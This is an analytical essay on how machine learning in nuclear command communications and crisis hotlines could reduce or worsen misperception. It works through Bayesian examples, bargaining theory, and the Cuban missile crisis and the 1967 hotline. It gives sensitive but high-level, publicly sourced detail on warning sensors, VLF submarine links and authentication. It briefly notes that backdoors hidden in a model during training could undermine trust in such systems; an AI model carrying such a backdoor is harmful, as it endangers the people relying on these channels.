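# AI-supported communication in nuclear command and its effect on uncertainty in a crisis

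## What nuclear communications do, and where uncertainty arises

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide how to respond, and send orders to its nuclear forces. Many nuclear-armed states also keep hotlines, which are dedicated links to the leaders or militaries of other states for use in a crisis. Both hotlines and internal channels (links inside one state's own NC3) can leave a leader with a false belief about what another state has done, can do or intends, which scholars of international relations call a misperception. Some engineers and policy analysts think that machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data, could make both kinds of channel more robust and so leave leaders uninformed less often.

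Governments publish little about their NC3. The United States publishes the most, so its system is the one outsiders can follow from end to end, but it is not typical. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes large differences between states. The United States and Russia run vast Cold War-era networks, each under a single decision-maker. China has a simpler system with less old hardware to work around. India and Pakistan give authority to councils and keep their command hubs close to their political centres, which raises the worry that one strike could disable the whole system.

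### What the system has to do

*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) sets out the five functions of NC3 listed by the Pentagon: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing forces, and managing them (their training, deployment and upkeep). Viewed purely as a communications problem, the work is a sequence in which sensors detect something, officers inform the leader, the leader decides, an order goes out, and the recipients confirm that it is genuine before acting on it.

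Two demands conflict throughout this sequence, which Cortino and Murphy call the "always/never" requirement. The forces must always be able to carry out a president's order, whatever the damage, and must never launch without one. The systems that have to meet both demands accumulated piecemeal over decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

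### One warning

Suppose a missile leaves a silo in Russia. Within minutes, an American satellite detects the infrared glow of its exhaust. Later, as the missile coasts towards North America, radars in places such as Alaska and Greenland detect the missile itself. The warning system uses both kinds of evidence under a rule the military calls dual phenomenology, which requires two independent sources based on different physical principles. Sunlight glinting off a cloud may cause a false detection by an infrared sensor, but it will not produce a radar echo.

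The rule's value depends on the two types of sensor being independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each type raised a false alarm in one hour out of a thousand. If their faults were unrelated, both would raise false alarms in the same hour about once in a million hours. Anything that links the two data streams, such as shared software with a flaw, makes simultaneous false alarms more likely.

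If the signs persist, officers convene a series of conferences over secure lines. According to *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), participants assess the warning data in the first conferences, coordinate the response in a missile attack conference as evidence of a launch grows stronger, and oversee the sending of orders in a final one. They follow a script because there is no time to improvise. The participants include the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Strategic Command, the military command responsible for American nuclear forces.

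A missile launched from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service in its account of who may order a launch, and one from a submarine near the American coast might take half that. Detection, assessment and launch procedures take up much of that time. Some analysts estimate that this leaves the president less than 10 minutes to understand the warning, weigh the options and decide.

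That figure applies only if the president wants to launch before the incoming warheads land, a condition that is often left out. The president can instead wait for better information, since submarines at sea might well survive an attack. Analysts disagree about how reassuring this is. Critics of prompt launch think that having the option invites a catastrophic mistake, while its defenders reply that a president would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. A leader will only want to wait if they believe that an order sent later will still get through, so the quality of outgoing communications affects how much time they have to judge incoming information.

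### One order

A president who decides to retaliate chooses from the plans in the "football", a briefcase that a military aide carries, and proves their identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit". The Pentagon's command center, working with Strategic Command, then turns the choice into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code. Operators send it by several routes at once, including satellites, ordinary military radio and aircraft that trail a very long wire antenna.

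The aircraft are there to communicate with submarines. Seawater absorbs most radio waves almost immediately, and a submarine that surfaces to listen gives up the concealment that makes it useful. Very low frequency radio (VLF, 3 to 30 kilohertz) penetrates seawater to a depth of 8 to 10 metres, according to Singh and Pal in *Submarine Communications*, so a deeper submarine has to trail an antenna up towards the surface.

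VLF radio is also slow. The Federation of American Scientists' *Very Low Frequency (VLF)* puts the US Navy's shore broadcast at 50 baud, which in the simplest case means 50 bits a second. At that rate, a page of 2,000 eight-bit characters would take more than five minutes to send, about half the time the president would have to decide. This is why the broadcast uses short codes.

In an emergency, operators can slow the signal further to make it more reliable. The transmitter represents each bit by a long string of brief pulses, called chips. The receiver adds them up, which strengthens the signal while the noise tends to cancel. An article from the Naval Submarine League, an American association for the submarine community, gives the theoretical gain in decibels as 10 log₁₀(chips per bit). With 1,000 chips per bit, the gain is 30 decibels, a thousandfold improvement in the signal-to-noise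 ratio, and the equipment can recover a message too faint for a radio operator to hear. If the chips are sent at a fixed rate, transmission also becomes a thousand times slower. This is textbook signal processing without machine learning, and a receiver based on machine learning has to outperform it to be worth installing.

When the message arrives, the crew confirm the order by comparing it with sealed authenticators, time-sensitive codes taken aboard beforehand. Two authorised people must act independently before the crew can act on the order. It is harder for the president to confirm that the crew have received it, because VLF only carries messages to the submarine, and a submarine that transmits a reply risks revealing its position.

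### Hotlines

On an internal channel, one government chooses the equipment, distributes the codes and trains the people at both ends, who share a language and, ideally, a purpose. None of this is true of a hotline. A rival controls the other end and may be frightened, lie or not answer. Governments use hotlines to ask questions and give assurances, for example about whether a launch was a test or whether the other side means to stop where it is. Hotlines don't carry launch orders or feed sensor data to a command post.

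Several of the most dangerous pairs of rivals already have hotlines. *Call Me Maybe*, an investigation posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists US hotlines with Russia and China, and Indian hotlines with Pakistan and China. It finds the reasoning behind hotlines clear but the empirical evidence that they work thin. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Why Do We Need Crisis Communications* notes that not every nuclear-armed state has a direct line to every other, and that no hotline joins more than two of them. In a crisis among three nuclear powers, governments would have to use separate bilateral lines, and each would have to guess what the other two were telling each other.

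### Four ways to be left uncertain

In *Securing the Signal*, Steins (2025) divides the failures of crisis channels into diplomatic and technical ones. Classifying them by what happened to the message is more useful for judging what a technology could repair. A message may fail to arrive, arrive altered, come from an impostor, or arrive intact and be misunderstood.

The simplest case is the loss of a message. Jamming, a severed cable, a cyberattack, the destruction of a satellite or an electromagnetic pulse can all cause it. An electromagnetic pulse is a burst of energy that disables electronics, produced by a nuclear explosion or a special-purpose weapon. The recipient cannot tell a lost message from one that was never sent. A submarine crew that receives nothing, for example, does not know whether the country is at peace or its transmitters have been destroyed.

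Alteration means that information arrives, but its content has changed on the way. Noise, a faulty component or an opponent can cause it. King's College London's *New study analyses impact of emerging technology on nuclear safety* gives the example of satellite spoofing, in which someone broadcasts incorrect signals to a satellite to falsify the data. A warning system that reports a nonexistent missile is another example, because the leader receives false information about what is in the sky. Technical faults have caused several such false alarms.

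An impostor sends a well-formed message under someone else's name. The recent worry is the deepfake, audio, video or an image that AI has made or altered to imitate a real person or event. Steins mentions fake video calls with European officials, including one that used the likeness of the mayor of Kyiv. The defence is authentication, which proves that a message comes from the stated sender and that nobody has altered it. Sealed codes provide this proof within one state. Rival governments must first agree on a method, and each must trust that it gives the other no way into its own systems.

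Messages can be misunderstood even when they arrive intact. American and Russian forces in Syria had a working communication line to help them avoid clashes. By Steins's account, Russia used it to tell American forces to leave a position before an attack, the Americans answered that they were staying, and the Russians misread the answer and attacked anyway, suffering dozens of casualties. Actions can be misunderstood too. Many NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, as Saltini and colleagues note, so a strike on a communications satellite in a conventional war could look like the start of a nuclear one.

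Real cases do not always fit a single category. After the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in 2023, China declined to respond to an American call. The line had not technically failed, so a better link would not have produced an answer, but the American side was left with the same silence as if its call had been lost.

Fixing one failure can also make another worse. Authentication guards against alteration and impostors but does not prevent misunderstanding, and it may cause more messages to be lost, because a strict check will sometimes reject a genuine message that noise has damaged. A looser check accepts more genuine messages but also more forgeries, which is the always/never problem at the scale of a single message.

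### Machine learning in the channel

In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules. A hand-written rule for missile warning might raise an alert whenever an object climbs faster than a certain speed. With machine learning, engineers collect many past tracks, label each one as a missile or something else, and run a procedure that adjusts numbers inside the program until its answers fit the labels. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Similar methods could flag a sensor whose readings have drifted from their usual pattern, which would help against alteration. The weak point is the data, because engineers can draw on many test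 launches but no example of a nuclear missile attack.

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results to the next layer. With enough layers and examples, a network can pick out patterns that nobody knows how to write rules for, such as speech in a noisy recording. In a nuclear channel, a network could similarly recover a weak or jammed radio signal, which would help prevent the loss of messages. It could also recognise jamming as it begins, so that the system switches to another route. Hays thinks AI tools could detect and route around such disruptions faster than human operators. However, an operator cannot tell from the weights why the network rejected a particular signal.

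A language model is a deep-learning system trained mostly to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing. A model that does this well can also translate, summarise and answer questions. On a hotline, it could produce a first translation within seconds and mark ambiguous phrases for a human interpreter to check first. This could help prevent misunderstandings, which better radio cannot do. But a model may also turn a deliberately vague threat into clear, fluent prose, hiding the vagueness that the leader needed to notice.

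AI support for hotlines is still only a proposal, and no publicly known hotline between nuclear-armed states relies on machine learning. Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* describes the best-known design for a new hotline, a proposed global crisis link called CATALINK, which aims instead for "radical simplicity", with as few components as possible. Fewer components leave less to attack and make the system easier for rivals to inspect.

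AI use is further along in internal channels. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Separating the hype from reality* (2025), Sylvia Mishra, who co-wrote the NC3 primer with Saltini, says that AI already works in the sensors and intelligence systems that feed NC3. The Future of Life Institute's policy brief *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* states that AI is not currently used in command functions themselves. The two statements are compatible because the first is about inputs to NC3 and the second is about the exercise of command.

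Using AI in a communication channel is different from using it to decide on a launch. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A state could fully honour that agreement while using machine learning to clean up a radio signal. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) also separates launch decisions from other uses of AI. It suggests that leaders declare they will not use AI in launch decisions, but says that AI in early warning could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation if it gave leaders more time.

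Communication and decision are harder to separate in practice. A president with under ten minutes to respond learns of an attack only through the communication system, and people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias). Software that filters the warning can therefore shape the decision without making it. The US Congress seems to have considered communications as well as the launch itself. Its defense authorization act for 2025 includes a policy statement that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the validation of communication from command authorities".

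## Theory: when a better channel reduces misperception

How much a warning should influence a leader depends on how often the same warning would appear without an attack. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, turns this into arithmetic. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 1 in 10,000, for instance, corresponds to odds of 1 to 9,999. When new evidence arrives,

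new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 should raise the estimate and a ratio below 1 should lower it. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves the estimate where it was, however clearly the message came through.

*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* applies this reasoning to the American warning system, whose sensors can miss an attack or raise a false alert. The paper treats probability as a degree of belief, which suits the subject because nobody can count how often past alarms turned out to be nuclear missile attacks.

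### One alarm, then two

In an example with invented numbers, a leader puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 10,000 before any alarm. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time when there is no attack. An alarm is therefore 990 times as likely during an attack as otherwise. Multiplying the starting odds by 990 gives odds of about 0.099, so the probability of an attack after an alarm is about 9%.

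That figure is low, even with such a good sensor, because attacks are rare. In 10,000 occasions like this one, the single attack produces one true alarm and the other 9,999 produce about ten false ones.

The starting estimate matters as much as the sensor. If tension had already led the leader to put the chance of attack at 1 in 100, the same alarm would raise it to about 91%. Opponents can also manipulate these beliefs. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes how an attacker might encourage watch officers to find harmless explanations for a real warning, or cause false alarms beforehand so that they hesitate over a real one. In the example, if officers came to believe the sensor's false alarm rate was 1%, they would put the chance of attack after an alarm at about 1%, when the true rate would justify 9%.

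If a second sensor of the same quality also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the leader can multiply the odds by 990 again, and the estimate rises to about 99%. Dual phenomenology, the American rule that requires two kinds of sensor, relies on this arithmetic. But if the second sensor shares the fault that set off the first, it would have raised an alarm even without an attack. Its likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the estimate stays near 9%.

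Partial overlap between the sensors' faults also makes two alarms much weaker evidence. If only one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms came from a fault that also triggers the second, two alarms would justify an estimate of about 49%.

This matters for machine learning because engineers may be tempted to run both data streams through the same software. Suppose a learned filter cuts each sensor's false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, but the remaining false alarms all come from the filter and so appear on both streams at once. Simultaneous false alarms, which used to occur once in a million occasions, would now occur once in 10,000. Two alarms together would justify putting the probability of an attack at about 50%, but an officer who still thought the streams were independent would be almost certain of one.

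*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an analyst's choice between alerting the leader now and waiting for more signals, which may be independent or correlated. Waiting uses up time the leader needs to respond. A second sensor is worth waiting for only if its errors are at least partly independent of the first sensor's.

More evidence can also leave a leader less certain, as when the first alarm in the example turned near-certainty of peace into serious doubt. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) notes more generally that examining signals may increase or decrease uncertainty, and that the decision-maker has to know which. A warning display that showed only "attack detected" would hide the difference between a 9% and a 99% chance of attack.

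### What silence means

With the estimated probability of an attack at 9%, the leader uses a hotline to ask the other government whether it has attacked, and it sends a denial. Suppose an innocent state would send one 99% of the time, and an attacker hoping to delay retaliation would send one 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.96, and the estimate falls from 9.0% to 8.7%. A better translation would not help, because an attacker would say the same thing.

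The leader learns more if no answer comes. An attacker might jam the line, destroy it or refuse to talk, so suppose that an attack brings silence 50% of the time, and that ordinary faults keep an innocent state from answering 10% of the time. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the leader's estimate of the probability of an attack to about 33%.

Engineers could improve this link in two ways, with quite different results. They could make it more reliable only in peacetime, so that an innocent state fails to answer 1% of the time but an attacker can still jam the line. Or they could make it both more reliable and resistant to jamming.

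| Link (illustrative) | Silence if attacking | Silence if innocent | Estimate after silence | Estimate after any answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 10% | 33% | 5% |
| More reliable in peacetime only | 50% | 1% | 83% | 5% |
| Also resistant to jamming | 5% | 1% | 33% | 9% |

The peacetime upgrade makes silence stronger evidence of guilt. Out of 1,000 crises that reach this point, about 910 involve an innocent state. On the ordinary link, 91 of those states fail to answer, and on the upgraded one only nine do. But each of those nine looks far more likely to be guilty. A leader who would retaliate if they put the probability of guilt at 50% would hold back after silence on the ordinary link and retaliate after silence on the upgraded one.

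A leader who knew the true figures and gave mistaken retaliation its proper weight would do no worse on average with the upgraded link, because they could ignore the extra information. The danger comes from believing the wrong figures. If engineers measured a 1% failure rate in peacetime but innocent states failed to answer 10% of the time in a crisis, the leader would think a silent state was 83% likely to be guilty when the evidence supported 33%. The 1% figure also holds only if the other government answers calls that get through, which better radio cannot ensure, as the unanswered American call of 2023 showed.

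A receiver based on machine learning could easily produce this mistake. If it were trained on everyday interference, it might work very well on ordinary days but no better than the old equipment against a jammer it had never encountered. Leaders who relied on its peacetime record would then misinterpret silence.

Resistance to jamming brings the estimate after silence back down to 33% and makes silence rare, whether or not the other side is attacking. On the first two links, any answer was mild evidence of innocence because it showed that nobody had cut the line. An attacker can get through on the robust link almost as easily as anyone else, so receiving an answer there means very little. Such a hotline can therefore help in judging an alarm only through what the two governments say on it.

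### When words carry information

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives the standard argument that cheap talk achieves little between rivals. In his model, state A can seize part of something in dispute, and state B then gives way or fights. A does not know how bad B would find a war. Seizing more gains A more if B gives way, but it also makes B more likely to fight. Unless A greatly fears war, its best choice carries some risk of one.

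Suppose B can first announce what it would fight for. Fearon proves that if the announcement does not itself affect either side's payoffs, A makes the same demand whatever B says (leaving aside cases in which A chooses at random), and the risk of war is the same as it would be without the announcement. If A demanded less after a particular announcement, B would make that announcement whether or not it was willing to fight, so A would learn nothing from it.

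Fearon's historical example is July 1914. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that his country could not accept military measures against Serbia. The warning arrived and was clear, but three days earlier the German secretary of state, Jagow, had written that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Meanwhile, the German chancellor hid how firmly Germany was backing Austria, and avoided asking Britain pointed questions that might have revealed it. The British foreign secretary may not have grasped the need for a stronger warning until 29 July. A faster or clearer line seems unlikely to have helped, because German leaders expected Russia to bluster and were concealing their own position.

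A signal can inform if a dishonest sender would lose too much by sending it. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* describes a related distinction that Jervis drew in 1970 between signals sent "on the cheap" and indices, which are behaviour too costly or too integral to the actor to fake. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can tie their hands, for example with a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking, or sink costs, for example by mobilising troops. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind, though he admits that this logic does not seem to hold in every real case. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. So a technology that made threats more believable would not necessarily make crises safer.

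A hotline denial is a reassurance, and reassurances are harder to make credible than threats. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a credible signal has to leave a dishonest sender worse off but need not do the same to an honest one. Threats often meet this condition, since a leader who really will fight loses nothing by promising to. The best-known ways to reassure a rival, such as cutting forces, leave even a peaceful state more exposed. Yoder writes mostly about rising powers over many years, so not all of the argument applies to a phone call lasting minutes, but the problem of exposure does.

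The accused state might be able to support its denial by landing its bombers and surfacing its submarines. Another illustrative calculation assumes that an innocent state would do this 60% of the time and an attacker 2% of the time. Seeing it happen would then cut the estimated probability of attack from 9% to about 0.3%. But an innocent state that feared attack itself might refuse, and asking for proof would then have raised the estimate to about 20%.

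Trager defends cheap talk in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), arguing that private threats carry information when they endanger the wider relationship between two states, because a state with little resolve will not want to risk that relationship for a bluff. This explains how quiet diplomacy can convey a threat, but it helps less with a denial, which does not antagonize the state that receives it. Fearon also allows that reputation can make words credible when states face similar situations often enough. However, false alarms of nuclear attack are too rare for a state to build much of a reputation.

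AI is more likely to make a message believable if the receiver can check what it claims. Machine learning does nothing for the bare claim "we have not attacked", because it helps honest and dishonest senders equally. Suppose instead that the other government replies that the object is a research rocket, and gives its launch time and the place where it will come down. If the object were a warhead, it would eventually depart from any harmless trajectory the sender had claimed. Software could translate the technical details and match them to the right radar track within seconds, and each further minute of agreement would lower the receiver's estimate of the probability of an attack. Much of this is ordinary physics, so machine learning would mainly handle the translation and pick out the object from messy data. The receiver would also have to use its own radar data, with software that the sender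 could not influence.

Machine learning could also help observers notice costly acts sooner, for example by picking out grounded bombers in satellite images. But software that can confirm where a rival's forces are can also help to target them.

The arguments above concern messages between rivals. Inside one state, the officer reporting an alarm and the president hearing it usually want the same thing, so they have little reason to mislead each other, and the cheap-talk problem largely disappears. A more accurate internal channel should therefore reduce error more directly than a more accurate hotline, as long as its users know how much to trust it.

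### The advantage of striking first

In Fearon's framework, some wars happen because the two sides cannot trust each other to keep the peace, even when neither lacks information. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. They may understand each other perfectly and still be unable to trust a truce, because talking does not remove the temptation to shoot.

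The mathematics is short. Let *x* be the share of the disputed good that state A receives in peacetime. A would win a war with probability *p*f if it struck first and *p*s if it struck second, and war would cost the two states *c*A and *c*B, measured as shares of the same good. A prefers peace if *x* is more than *p*f − *c*A, and B prefers peace if *x* is less than *p*s + *c*B. A peaceful division that neither wants to break therefore exists only if

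*p*f − *p*s < *c*A + *c*B

Suppose war would cost each side 0.2 of the value of what they dispute. If A would win with probability 0.8 by striking first and 0.3 by striking second, the difference of 0.5 is greater than the combined cost of 0.4, so under any division at least one side would gain by attacking first. If both states make their command links more likely to survive, so that a surprise attack no longer paralyses the victim, the probabilities might become 0.7 and 0.4. Neither side would then gain by attacking first if A's share were between 0.5 and 0.6.

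A real nuclear war would cost far more than 0.2, so the condition should normally hold by a wide margin. It is more likely to fail if one side thinks a first strike on the other's command system would prevent most of the retaliation. Fearon thought first-strike advantages had been an important cause of only a few wars. Still, the condition implies that a sturdier internal channel can improve crisis stability even if it carries no messages to the rival, provided the rival believes it is sturdy.

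### Would opaque software weaken deterrence?

In a 2020 article for the defence news site C4ISRNET, Reiner, Wehsener and Miller argued that nuclear threats are only as credible as the NC3 behind them, and that NC3 with machine learning is likely to be less credible to rivals, "particularly in the short term". Machine learning exposes systems to new kinds of attack, including backdoors hidden in a model during training and small input changes that cause large errors. States also struggle to show each other what they can do in cyberspace, because digital operations are secret and hard to attribute.

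The three authors did not oppose the technology itself. They said that using deep learning for signal processing and for sending voice and data would make communications more reliable and accurate. About 39% of the 99 publicly identifiable American NC3 systems on their list seemed plausible candidates for deep learning. Applying that share to a high-end estimate of 240 systems gives 93 or more, assuming the systems missing from the list resemble those on it. The authors also said that none of the people designing the next generation of NC3 had said they intended to use deep learning in these systems.

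Credibility has two parts here, which match the always/never requirement. A rival must believe that retaliation would follow an attack and that no launch will come without an order.

The argument about retaliation seems overstated for well-armed states. If a rival expects the harm from retaliation to be ten times its gains from attacking, it should expect a net loss whenever the chance of retaliation exceeds 10%. Attacking would still be a very bad choice if opaque software lowered the rival's estimate of that chance from 95% to 85%. A fall from 12% to 8% would matter, but only a state with very fragile forces or command links is near that threshold.

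The argument about unordered launches is stronger. A rival who thinks learned software makes an accidental launch more likely will begin every crisis with a higher estimate of danger. In the sensor example, raising the starting estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 raises the estimate after a single alarm from 9% to about 50%, so one state's choice of software can make the other state's false alarms more dangerous.

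Both effects depend on what the rival knows. The rival already cannot see inside the present American system, which Reiner and colleagues themselves call highly complex and opaque, and it may never learn that a particular radio contains a neural network. Their article does not test how rivals would react. Later surveys have tested reactions to automated nuclear threats, a more drastic use of machines than putting a neural network in a radio receiver.

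A state that wanted to repair its credibility could send costly signals about the software itself. A 2023 brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveys ways to do this for AI. Besides tied hands and sunk costs, it lists instalment costs and reducible costs. Instalment costs fall due later, as with sustained verification of AI systems. A state incurs reducible costs at the start but can recover them over time, as with investment in more interpretable models. Both measures would have to be in place well before a crisis. Verification in NC3 would also mean showing a rival the equipment it would most like to disable.

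### Confidence in a second strike

The effect of AI may also depend on how secure a state already feels. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that states are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways the more confident they are in their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A secure state gains little from speed and has no reason to risk accidents for it. A state that fears losing its leaders or its missiles in the first minutes may accept an unreliable system because the alternative looks worse. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be tempted to do this. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) makes an earlier version of the argument, mostly about automation with hand-written rules.

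Horowitz combines this with an account of how trust in a technology changes. At first, users expect too much and stop checking the machine. After disappointments, there is a "trust gap" in which they use it less than its performance justifies. With experience, their beliefs about the machine come to match its performance, which he calls calibration.

These are errors about the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. Suppose the true ratio for a learned warning system's alarms is 99, but officers have been told it is 990. They will estimate a 9% chance of attack when the correct figure is 1%. In the trust gap, officers instead underrate the system's evidence, and might dismiss software that had correctly identified a false alarm. Horowitz thinks a small trust gap might be useful in missile warning, as a hedge against automation bias. That seems right for systems that report attacks, but less obviously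 right for one that reports that an alarm is false, because distrust would push the leader towards wrongly believing that an attack is under way.

The second-strike argument is plausible, but the cases that might test it have other explanations. Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons despite its large nuclear arsenal. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's perceived weakness in conventional forces, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. If a state with so many warheads can still have low confidence, researchers need a way to measure that confidence separately from the risky behaviour it is supposed to explain. Horowitz also argues that autocrats may turn to algorithms because they distrust their own soldiers. North Korea is both insecure and autocratic, so its choices could not show which motive was at work. Horowitz says the evidence is too thin to support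 even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect strategic stability.

A rival's AI could erode a state's confidence by tracking its mobile missile launchers or submarines. Horowitz doubts this will be easy, since launchers move before weapons arrive, and finding submarines would take huge numbers of sensors with better batteries than now exist.

Applied to communication links, the argument implies that insecure states, which have the most to gain from links that survive an attack, are also the most likely to install one before anyone knows how it fails. Such links would let their leaders wait before deciding. Secure states can test a new receiver for years and keep the old one as a backup. Horowitz is mainly concerned with automated warning and launch, however. An insecure state that used machine learning only to recover a faint radio signal, and still checked the order with codes,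 would run a much smaller risk. Horowitz and colleagues counted faster delivery of leaders' decisions among the possible benefits of automation.

### When states mean different things by deterrence

Even calibrated users of a secure system may misread the other side's actions. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) argues that AI will amplify the differences between Russian and Western ideas of deterrence. Western writers mostly use "deterrence" to mean discouraging an attack by threatening a response. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back", and it includes taking the initiative with military and non-military measures, in peace and war. Russian policy also values ambiguity. The 2024 edition of its nuclear deterrence principles includes keeping an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation.

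A Western model might treat the movement of some Russian missile units during a crisis as ten times more probable before an attack than otherwise. With that likelihood ratio, seeing such a move would raise the estimated probability of an attack from 9% to about 50%. If Russian commanders in fact make such moves just as often to deter an opponent, the correct ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 9%. This error can occur even when both sides have excellent sensors and a perfect hotline, because it comes from the assumptions about what the move means.

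Zatsepina acknowledges that human analysts already make this mistake when they assume that Russian strategists think as they do. Yarhi-Milo argues that personal biases and organisational interests shape which signs of an adversary's intentions people find credible, and predicts that political leaders and intelligence services in the same state will find different signs credible. To show that AI makes matters worse, one has to explain what it adds to these human failings.

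Zatsepina points to speed, opacity and the authority that a machine's recommendation can acquire under stress. Another reason follows from the sensor example. If analysts in several agencies consult the same model, they will share its errors, and their agreement will wrongly look like independent confirmation. However, officials can test a model in peacetime on thousands of hypothetical crises, under both Russian and Western assumptions, and see where its answers diverge. It would be hard to test a senior analyst's habits this way.

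Zatsepina lists several stabilising uses that other scholars have proposed, such as simulations that help leaders understand a rival's motives and red lines, but thinks they depend on transparency and mutual trust that rarely exist. Zatsepina concludes that more AI does not mean more stability under current conditions. This conclusion rests on a close reading of doctrine and official statements, and Zatsepina makes no claim about what AI Russia has put into its nuclear decision-making. The evidence is enough to establish that the two sides could misread each other, but not that analysts would do so more often with AI support than without it. Horowitz's reluctance to give a verdict on that question fits the evidence better.

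The Russian emphasis on ambiguity also limits what any improvement to a hotline could achieve. Translation software might translate a Russian message exactly for an American president and mark the phrases that could be read in two ways. But if the Russian government had chosen those phrases to keep the president uncertain, it would probably give another ambiguous answer when asked which meaning it intended.

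## The historical record of hotlines and false alarms

In October 1962 the leaders of the United States and the Soviet Union had no quick way to ask each other what they meant. The Soviet Union had put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the US Navy was blockading the island. In a letter to President John F. Kennedy on 26 October, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to stop shipping arms to Cuba if the United States promised not to invade it (Khrushchev, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*). A messenger brought the letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. (9:43 a.m. in Washington). According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*, it took more than eleven hours to translate the letter, cable it to the State Department and get it to the White House.

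The embassy dated its cable 7 p.m. Moscow time. If the translation was ready by then, it had taken just over two hours, and transmission and handling in Washington took the other nine. Machine translation could have saved about two of the eleven hours, and a direct link most of the rest. Of the four ways a channel can fail, this delay comes closest to loss, since Kennedy spent most of a day planning without knowing of an offer his embassy already had.

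By 28 October the two leaders were communicating by public broadcast, which was faster than going through diplomats but exposed their bargaining to everyone listening. Khrushchev announced on Moscow radio that he would withdraw the missiles, and Kennedy (1962), in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, answered the broadcast before the official text had reached him.

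Some of the confusion was about who had authorised a message, not about speed. On the day of Khrushchev's letter, the KGB's station chief in Washington, who went by the name of Alexander Fomin, suggested a similar deal to an American journalist over lunch. Kennedy and his advisers inferred that Moscow had coordinated the two approaches and took Fomin's as official confirmation, but he was acting on his own initiative. Authentication would not have helped, because it would have confirmed that Fomin was a Soviet official without showing whether anyone had authorised his proposal.

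Miller recounts in *Nuclear Hotlines* that a second letter from Khrushchev arrived the next day, contradicting the first, and the White House had to guess why. The State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis* notes that the two sides struggled to understand each other despite the flurry of messages, and "perhaps because of it".

### The Moscow–Washington line

The delays led both governments to set up a direct link, which began working in August 1963. It was a teletype, which prints text typed at the other end. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) explains that the planners had rejected a telephone because it invited hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslation. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (FAS, 1963) makes each government responsible for getting incoming messages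 to its own leader promptly.

The hotline's first serious test came in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan. The Soviet Union backed the Arab states, and the United States was close to Israel. The two sides exchanged 20 messages over six days, nearly all between the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Lyndon Johnson. Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes in which either side used the line during the Cold War. Scholars can easily read the messages from only the 1967 episode, so most of what outsiders know about a nuclear hotline in a crisis comes from that war.

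The most dangerous exchange was on 10 June. Israeli troops were advancing in Syria, and Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union would take action, "including military", unless they stopped within hours. The State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* gives the times at which operators, translators and the president dealt with each message that morning. One can use these times to work out how long each step took in three rounds of messages.

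| Stage (minutes) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow to Washington | 4 | 8 | 3 | 15 |
| First translation | 8 | 8 | 6 | 22 |
| Delivery to Johnson | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| Johnson approves a reply | 25 | 45 | 11 | 81 |
| Operators send it | 9 | 8 | 4 | 21 |
| Whole round | 51 | 74 | 27 | 152 |

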